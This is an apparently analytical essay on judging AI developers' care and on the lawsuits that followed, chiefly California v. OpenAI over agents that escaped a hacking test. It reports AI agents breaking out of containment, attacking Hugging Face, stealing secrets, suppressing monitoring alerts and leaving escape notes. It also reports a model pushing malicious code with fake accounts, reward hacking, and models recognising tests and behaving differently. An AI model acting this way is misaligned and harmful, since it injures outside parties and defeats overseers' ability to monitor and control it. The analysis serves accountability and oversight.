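Models' ability to recognise tests is a problem for shutdown drills, and it also makes every other good test result weaker evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intends.

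Suppose a flawed model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, its chance of passing 100 tests in a row is about 0.6% (0.95^100). If it recognises 96 of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other four can reveal the flaw, and its chance of passing rises to 81% (0.95^4). An auditor who initially put the probability of a flaw at 20% could, after the model passed all 100 tests, lower it to about 0.15% if the model can't recognise tests, but only to 17% if it recognises 96 of them. At that rate of recognition, it would take about 2,500 tests to provide as much evidence as 100 tests that the model can't recognise.

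That is the worst case, because a model may suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. An auditor can compare runs in which the model raised the possibility with runs in which it didn't. But if the model raised it in 96% of runs, a thousand runs would include only 40 in which it didn't, and it may have suspected a test in some of those without mentioning it. Monitoring records have a related weakness, since some models can misbehave in ways that monitors miss.

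Bad behaviour in a test keeps most of its value as evidence even when the model believes its targets are simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during a hacking test run by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such conduct as important evidence even if the model thinks the setting is fake. This is sound advice, because otherwise a developer could excuse every failed test while still taking credit for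 every pass.

The July incident also shows how two organisations with different interests can corroborate each other. AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model, so each had reason to blame the other. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as AISI's analysis, accepts that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. An auditor can therefore rely on the account of what happened but shouldn't yet attribute the newer models' better behaviour to training.

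Records of real use can help show whether a developer took reasonable care. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that a limited group inside the company used before any release. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. Real use exposes people to whatever goes wrong, so a careful developer starts with few users and gives the model little access to outside systems.

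### Comparing developers with their peers

Other developers' safeguards show what was feasible and roughly what it cost. A fair comparison covers safeguards against the same danger, on models of similar ability, within the same few months. It should also look at what each company did, since a developer with a modest plan may have better safeguards than one with an ambitious plan.

If most comparable developers suspend suspect agents automatically, a developer that waits for an analyst may still have a good reason. For example, its agents may be unable to reach the internet, so a delay does less harm. But it should be able to produce a document, written before anything went wrong, that gives this reason. If it never considered automatic suspension, the comparison with other developers is strong evidence of carelessness.

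A company's care is harder to judge by comparison with its peers when they have all lowered their standards. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, which assesses nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. Each of the four would look normal if compared only with the other three.

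If four companies separately tested a precaution and dropped it, their decisions would be good evidence that it wasn't worth having. But if they dropped it because they feared falling behind one another, the four decisions provide little more evidence than one would, and that evidence concerns competition rather than safety. An auditor should ask each company what it has learned since promising to take the precaution. Some answers that cite competition may be reasonable, because a pause by one developer achieves less if its rivals carry on. But saying that competitors changed their promises explains the decision without justifying it, and a court applying *The T.J. Hooper* could find the whole industry careless.

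A clause in the OpenAI framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, then acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These limits are useful, but if every developer adopted the clause, all of them could move towards the safeguards of the least protective company. Each would also judge its own effect on overall risk, and several small increases can add up to a large one.

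An auditor can avoid measuring against a falling standard by recording the strongest safeguard that any comparable developer has operated, with the date. A company that later does less then has to explain what changed, even if everyone else is doing less too.

### Auditors, insiders and certificates

Independent audits are the most familiar remedy, but companies can drop voluntary ones when they become inconvenient. AI Lab Watch writes that OpenAI ignored an earlier promise to have independent parties audit its evaluations, and that the 2025 framework provides for outside review only if the company thinks a release warrants it. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI tested the next version before its release,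 but Anthropic was free to decide whether to submit it.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Published Its AI Governance Framework Before the Laws Required It* reports that Illinois legislators passed an audit requirement in May 2026. OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law would build on the Illinois bill and others, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

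Even if the law requires an audit, it matters who picks the auditor. Suppose each of five firms independently has a 30% chance of approving a poor safety programme. If the developer can consult all five and hire the one with the most favourable view, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If a regulator assigns one of the firms instead, the chance of approval is 30%. Audits also cost money, and they can turn into box-ticking in fields like frontier AI, where there are few measures of good work.

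Evaluators with access like an employee's can read internal messages, question engineers and run a model without its safeguards, so the developer has less control over what they find. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. But such access adds a security risk, because each additional person near the weights is another route for theft. Outside testing can also cause harm itself, as AISI's July test did. Evaluators may grow too friendly with the staff they work beside, which is why the NRC limits how long inspectors stay at one site. And if evaluators depend on the developer's permission, they may hesitate to publish anything that could lead the developer to withdraw it. A statutory right of access would remove that last problem.

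Whistleblower protection takes few resources and reveals facts that no visitor would think to ask about. Under the Preparedness Framework, any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about a possible violation and ask for a summary of test results. An auditor should ask how many employees have done so and what happened next. The main objection is that protection works only if someone notices a problem and is willing to risk their career over it. SB 53's specific protections cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers who might see something alarming. Some complaints will also be mistaken or malicious, so it is best to treat a complaint as a reason to look for documents.

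Legislators could also require courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified the developer. This would give the developer some certainty and a reason to allow outside review, and courts would avoid repeating a technical review. But the presumption would shift the burden of proof onto victims, who know least about what happened inside the company. It would also reward developers for satisfying the certifier instead of looking for new dangers, and a certificate can go out of date within weeks if the company changes its model.

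Of the four methods, a presumption carries the most risk, because a developer can use it as a legal defence even when the certifier's work was weak. It is justified only if a victim can rebut it and it covers no more than the certifier examined. It should lapse when the developer makes a major change to the model, and a developer that withheld relevant evidence from the certifier should lose it altogether.

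## Proving a breach in court: California v. OpenAI and related suits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The court will have to judge OpenAI's care from the kinds of record an auditor examines, such as alerts, staff decisions and public promises. At the start of December the case consisted mostly of Bonta's allegations, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. But OpenAI had already conceded several important facts in a technical report published in August.

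### The attack and the warnings before it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards switched off when agents escaped onto the internet. According to KQED, the agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in with the help of stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the company's report as summarised in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). Much of this happened within 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

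The weeks before the attack matter more for judging care:

| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board | OpenAI's report |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to agents using the message board; they let the test continue | OpenAI's report |
| July | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face over about two and a half days | California's allegation |
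| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Agents break into OpenAI's own systems and go on to gain administrator access to part of its cloud | OpenAI's report |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI |

The agents obtained 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems, including some that gave access to the tool behind the June alert. That break-in began three days after Hugging Face's announcement. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If OpenAI already knew on 19 July, it left dangerous agents running after a clear warning; if it didn't, its monitoring failed.

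### What California alleges and wants

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and broke its own policies in doing so. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. By his account, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

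Bonta makes these allegations "based on information and belief", meaning the state thinks they are true but doesn't claim direct knowledge. He complains of receiving little information, so the state's case probably still depends heavily on public reports and OpenAI's admissions. The lawsuit gives the state stronger means of obtaining internal records.

The state's two main claims are unfair competition and public nuisance. California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Public nuisance is a much older claim against anyone who substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the whole public shares, for example by polluting a river. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous.

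The nuisance claim looks weaker. A public nuisance must affect a considerable number of people, and OpenAI can argue that its agents attacked a limited number of organisations and that a risk to everyone else does not yet interfere with anyone's rights. Bonta answers that any computer connected to the internet could be the next target. He objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments in the press release announcing the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026). That is a real cost, but the state will need evidence that people are already bearing it.

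*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants an order to stop the unlawful practices, repayment of money people lost because of them, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

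Repayment would probably do little for Hugging Face. Under the Unfair Competition Law, courts generally order a defendant to return only what it obtained from the victim, and OpenAI didn't receive the money Hugging Face spent on repairs. Hugging Face would probably have to file its own lawsuit to recover that money. Profits are also hard to identify, because OpenAI earns nothing directly from an internal test. The state would have to show that skipping precautions let OpenAI sell a product sooner or more cheaply.

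OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Since July, OpenAI has published its technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps are relevant to whether the public still needs a court order, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI was careful in June.

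### Why the state relied on general law

The complaint's heading cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute but not SB 53. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and no published account of the Hugging Face attack describes any of these.

The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, so KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is probably too broad. But the state would still have to prove that the agents deceived OpenAI, and escaping through a software flaw may involve no deception. It would also have to prove that their conduct showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore had a respectable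 argument that it was not required to report to California.

Bonta's allegation about internal policies might support a claim that OpenAI broke its published safety framework, and therefore SB 53. But that claim would depend on how a court read OpenAI's wording, which has already caused one dispute. An unfair-competition claim avoids much of this difficulty. It also lets a judge order changes and doesn't require the attorney general to prove that anyone lost money. The state could still use SB 53 to support this claim, because an "unlawful" practice can include a breach of another statute.

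OpenAI could argue that the legislature has already decided which AI incidents matter, and that a judge shouldn't use a general law to add more. California's Supreme Court held in 1999 that courts can't treat conduct as unfair if the legislature has permitted it, but it distinguished permitting conduct from merely failing to forbid it. SB 53 doesn't permit a developer to let its agents attack other companies, so this defence should fail against the claim as a whole. The defence would be stronger if the state sought penalties only for failing to report the attack.

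### Could OpenAI have foreseen the attack?

Judges decide unfair-competition cases in California without juries, so this dispute will depend less on how jurors react to a frightening story. Foreseeability matters most to the claims that OpenAI acted unfairly or created a nuisance.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively. By late May its staff had seen agents reach the internet. OpenAI can answer that nobody knew of the flaw the agents used to escape, and that reaching the internet is very different from breaking into another company.

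The state has the better argument. As in a negligence case, a judge would probably ask only whether OpenAI could foresee the general kind of harm. Once a company knows that agents built for hacking can escape, an attack on an outsider is the obvious danger. Pusateri's reply also helps the state, because OpenAI could have anticipated a problem that every major lab has identified.

OpenAI's investigation also found that the company's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. In one case, Sabin reports, an agent broke into a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. California can use this finding to argue that OpenAI helped cause the behaviour. The finding is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew before the attack, unless internal records show that staff noticed the pattern at the time.

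### What safeguards did the test need?

The complaint criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from experimental models, but the company had a good reason to do so, because a hacking test with the filters on would mainly measure the filters. The stronger criticism concerns what OpenAI used instead to contain the models, and how staff responded when containment appeared to be failing.

Staff could have paused the test after the June alert. Suppose a day's pause would have cost $500,000 in idle computers and staff time, and an attack on an outside company would cause $50 million in damage. If a pause would have let staff find and fix the problem, it was worth its cost as long as the chance of an attack was above

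$500,000 / $50 million = 1%

After the escapes in May, a careful company could easily have put the chance higher than that.

OpenAI's best answer would be that its staff see many alarming alerts that lead to nothing. If they had received 500 alerts like this one and only one had preceded an attack, pausing for each would have cost $250 million to prevent $50 million in damage. With 50 such alerts, pausing would have cost $25 million and been the right policy. Lawyers on both sides should therefore find out how many comparable alerts there were, counting only those that came after staff had seen agents escape, because an alert means more once the danger is known.

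The volume of data doesn't fully excuse a company. In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 colleagues repeated press accounts that OpenAI ran several high-speed evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. If that is true, a careful company would have run fewer tests at a time or let software pause them automatically.

OpenAI may also point to what its competitors do. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during tests before release. OpenAI's precautions may therefore have been typical. As in *The T.J. Hooper*,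 a court could still find them inadequate, and the incidents at Anthropic and Meta suggest that the usual precautions don't work.

### Do OpenAI's promises set the standard?

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that it promised testing environments strong enough to keep models from breaking out. If the state proves that such statements were likely to deceive the public, it can win on the "fraudulent" part of the law even if OpenAI's precautions were as good as anyone's. OpenAI would then be liable for misdescribing its safeguards, regardless of which safeguards the law required.

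OpenAI will probably argue that its statements expressed general aims, and that people who pay for ChatGPT don't choose it because of how the company runs internal tests. This argument would work for a sentence such as "safety is central to our mission". It would be much weaker for a statement that staff monitor every test, because that is a checkable factual claim. The state should set out each statement separately, with its date and the evidence that it was untrue on that date.

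The promises should carry less weight in deciding whether OpenAI acted unfairly. A company's policy is good evidence of what it considered necessary and feasible. But treating every internal policy as the legal minimum would reward developers for writing weak ones. It is fairer to ask whether staff who departed from the policy had a sensible reason at the time.

### Would more care have prevented the attack?

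The state can seek civil penalties for a deceptive or unfair practice without proving that the practice caused the Hugging Face attack. Causation matters more to the nuisance claim, and would be essential if Hugging Face sued for negligence.

In its report, OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Constantin's headline makes the stronger claim that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. But an earlier response might have failed if, for example, staff had removed the message board but left the agents' route to the internet open, or had stopped one evaluation while another continued.

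On the facts in OpenAI's report, though, it seems likely that a careful investigation in June would have prevented the July incident. Sabin reports that the agents built their message board in the service whose flaw they later used to reach the internet. A careful investigation would have started with that service. Even without discovering the flaw, OpenAI could have disconnected the service from the outside world until it understood how agents had escaped in May. California would need to show that the July test used the same environment, and that disconnecting the service would have closed every route the agents could have taken.

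OpenAI's later repairs will probably help the state less than they appear to, because California's rules of evidence don't allow a party to prove negligence by showing that the defendant added a safeguard after an accident. The rule exists so that companies don't hesitate to fix dangers. The state could still use the repairs to show that a safeguard was feasible if OpenAI denied it, and could cite OpenAI's admission about the early signals.

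### What the court could order

An injunction has to tell OpenAI what to do. An order to use "adequate safeguards" would be as vague as the one in *LabMD*. An order to stop committing unfair practices would only repeat the statute. If the state wins, it could ask for specific terms such as these:

1. OpenAI must not run a hacking test with safeguards off on any system that has a route to the internet, including a service that downloads software. Every three months, an assessor the court has approved tries to break out of the test environment.
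2. If a monitor detects an agent outside its permitted environment, software suspends the whole test within two minutes. Two people who don't work on that test must approve a restart in writing.
3. OpenAI must tell the attorney general and any affected organisation within 72 hours of confirming that an agent has entered an outside system.
4. OpenAI must keep the complete logs of every such test for two years, on storage that the agents can't reach.

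The second and fourth terms must also work when an agent interferes with them. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. The assessor should therefore give a hostile agent the access it would have in a real test and check whether the suspension still works.

OpenAI could object that the first term would make its tests less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. That is a fair point, and the court could allow exceptions for simulations of the internet. These would measure a model's abilities somewhat less well, but outsiders would no longer bear the risk of tests on the real internet. The order should expire after two years unless the state shows it is still needed, because precautions that suit today's models may soon be out of date.

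### Florida's negligence claim

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns ChatGPT's effect on its users, alleging that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and collected children's data without their parents' consent.

Unlike California's suit, Florida's explicitly pleads negligence. It alleges that OpenAI owed a duty of care in designing, marketing and distributing ChatGPT, and breached that duty by designing an unsafe product, testing it inadequately and failing to warn of its risks. The state seeks damages for itself and its citizens. A separate count alleges gross negligence.

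Pleading negligence lets Florida seek compensation, which civil penalties don't provide, but the state then has the harder task of connecting particular failures to particular injuries and explaining why it should recover money for harm to individuals. In each case OpenAI can argue that something else was the main cause. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that, in three private suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has already argued that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The first defence would be little use over the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's own agents broke in during a company test and no outside criminal was involved.

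Florida also seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The penalties apply only to wilful violations, but the act treats a violation as wilful if the company "should have known" its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Because "should have known" is also the language of negligence, the same evidence about warnings and ignored risks could support both the penalties and the negligence claim.

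In September a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had prepared for the dispute over jurisdiction by stating in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had been careless. It may help Florida obtain a broad order, because *LabMD* binds federal courts in Florida but not state courts.

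Two weeks later Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion relies on the Hugging Face breach and other intrusions by OpenAI's agents. Florida also asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT.

The request about new models has several weaknesses. The June complaint is about a chatbot's effect on its users, so evidence about agents hacking other companies doesn't fit the claims well. "Independent safety guardrails" is too vague for an engineer to know what to build. And Florida wants its court to control development by a company based in San Francisco, which invites the objection that one state is regulating work done in another.

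Florida's lawyers point out that OpenAI's leaders have publicly called for limits on AI, and write that the defendants have "asked the government to tie them to the mast". But a company can sincerely support a rule that slows every developer and still oppose an order that slows only that company. Altman's statements are better evidence that OpenAI recognised the danger than that it agreed to this remedy.

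### Investigations by other states

The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August, including Florida's, asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. They demanded that it protect whistleblowers and preserve 11 categories of evidence, including staff complaints, earlier intrusions and notes agents had left for future versions of themselves. They also repeated press reports that one agent left instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls, and that monitoring had become disconnected in earlier tests.

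The demand to preserve records may be the most useful part of the letter, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks court penalties. Stopping the tests altogether would have a serious drawback, since OpenAI could then release a model without knowing how well it hacks. The exception for tests that OpenAI shows to be safe makes the demand to stop testing more reasonable, although the letter doesn't specify what proof would be enough.

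Among the other signatories, Alabama has gone furthest. On 24 August its Attorney General announced a subpoena and an investigation into whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Boone counts at least eight states with suits over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults. Those cases mostly concern conversations with users, so they will establish less about how developers must contain an agent.

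### The suit to stop frontier development

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same law as Bonta's complaint but seeks to halt frontier development, whereas California wants OpenAI to change how it works.

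The nonprofits base much of their case on what the companies have said. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and the estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly. They also cite Anthropic's warning, in its filing for a public share offering, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. And they list smaller incidents, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

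These statements make it hard for the companies to call a catastrophe unforeseeable. They are much weaker evidence that any particular practice is unfair, because a chief executive who believes AI is dangerous may also believe that a careful company should build it before a careless one does. The nonprofits answer that the companies have no reliable way to control their models and no realistic plan to prevent harm, so continued development is itself the unfair practice. That argument is serious, but if it succeeded, executives might stop discussing risks in public.

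Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits are private plaintiffs, so they can bring an unfair-competition claim only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits may be able to show that they did this, but they would have to separate the extra work from what they would have done anyway.

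Even if these plaintiffs can sue, a judge may refuse to decide whether society should continue building frontier models. California courts can decline to issue an unfair-competition order if doing so would require them to settle complex economic policy, which they usually leave to legislators. Bonta's narrower case is much easier for a court to handle because a judge can rule that OpenAI should have paused a test in June without deciding how powerful AI should become.

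| Case | Main legal basis | What the plaintiff wants | Latest step described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | Unfair competition; public nuisance | Changed practices, repayment, profits and penalties | Filed 16 November |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive and unfair practices; negligence | Damages, penalties and limits on new models | Returned to state court; injunction motion of 28 September |
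| Alabama investigation | Deceptive practices | Documents | Subpoena announced 24 August |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund and others v. five developers | Unfair competition | A halt to frontier development | Filed 12 November |

### How the penalty depends on what a court counts

California could collect up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum total depends on what the judge counts as one violation. The calculations below use the same summer's events, except for the last row, which assumes that OpenAI's promises misled a million customers.

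| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum against one defendant |
|---|---|---|
| The decision on 27 June to continue the test | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each day from 27 June to 19 July | 23 | $57,500 |
| Each alleged loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each automated action against Hugging Face | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| Each misled customer | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

The complaint names two OpenAI companies, so these maximums would double if the court held both liable for every violation. The judge can set a lower amount based on how serious, lasting and deliberate the conduct was and how much the defendant can pay.

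Counting automated actions is the least convincing way to justify a large penalty. The law punishes business practices, and no one at OpenAI made 17,000 decisions to attack Hugging Face. The count also depends on how an agent divides up its work, so a slower attack that did more damage could lead to a smaller fine. The state could reply that a company should be responsible for everything its agents do, but seeking a higher amount for each day or incident would be a more sensible way to reflect the scale of the attack.

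Bonta's claim of deception could support a far larger penalty. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was based on $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations, which were counted from the company's deceptive communications. If OpenAI made misleading statements about its testing to a large audience, the state may be able to win more by counting those statements as violations than by counting the attacks.

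The statutes and bills written for frontier AI set much larger sums per violation, but it's uncertain whether any of them would apply to the July attack.

| Law | What the state or federal government would have to prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law (in force) | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | $2,500 per violation |
| SB 53 (in force) | OpenAI broke its published framework or another duty, such as reporting | $1 million per violation |
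| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A breach of its safety duties that caused listed harm or an imminent threat to the public | $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a later one, if training the model took $300 million of computing power |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | OpenAI lacked a shutdown capability, failed to report a covered incident or defied an order | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day under the emergency provisions |

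One SB 53 violation can carry as large a penalty as 400 violations of the Unfair Competition Law, but OpenAI may not have violated SB 53. SB 1047 would have suited these facts better because it included a duty of reasonable care, and California could have argued that downloading private code was theft. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, OpenAI would not have owed a penalty merely for letting the test run in June, since the bill contains no general duty to stop a model. The bill's exclusion for structured testing might also have covered the whole episode.

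Financial penalties under the Unfair Competition Law alone are unlikely to change OpenAI's behaviour unless the court counts deceptive statements as violations. Florida's complaint values the company at more than $850 billion, so even a $42.5 million penalty would be about 0.005% of its value. Legislators who want a more predictable penalty could define what counts as one violation, for example each day on which a developer knows, or should know, that an agent has unauthorised access to an outside system and fails to cut it off.
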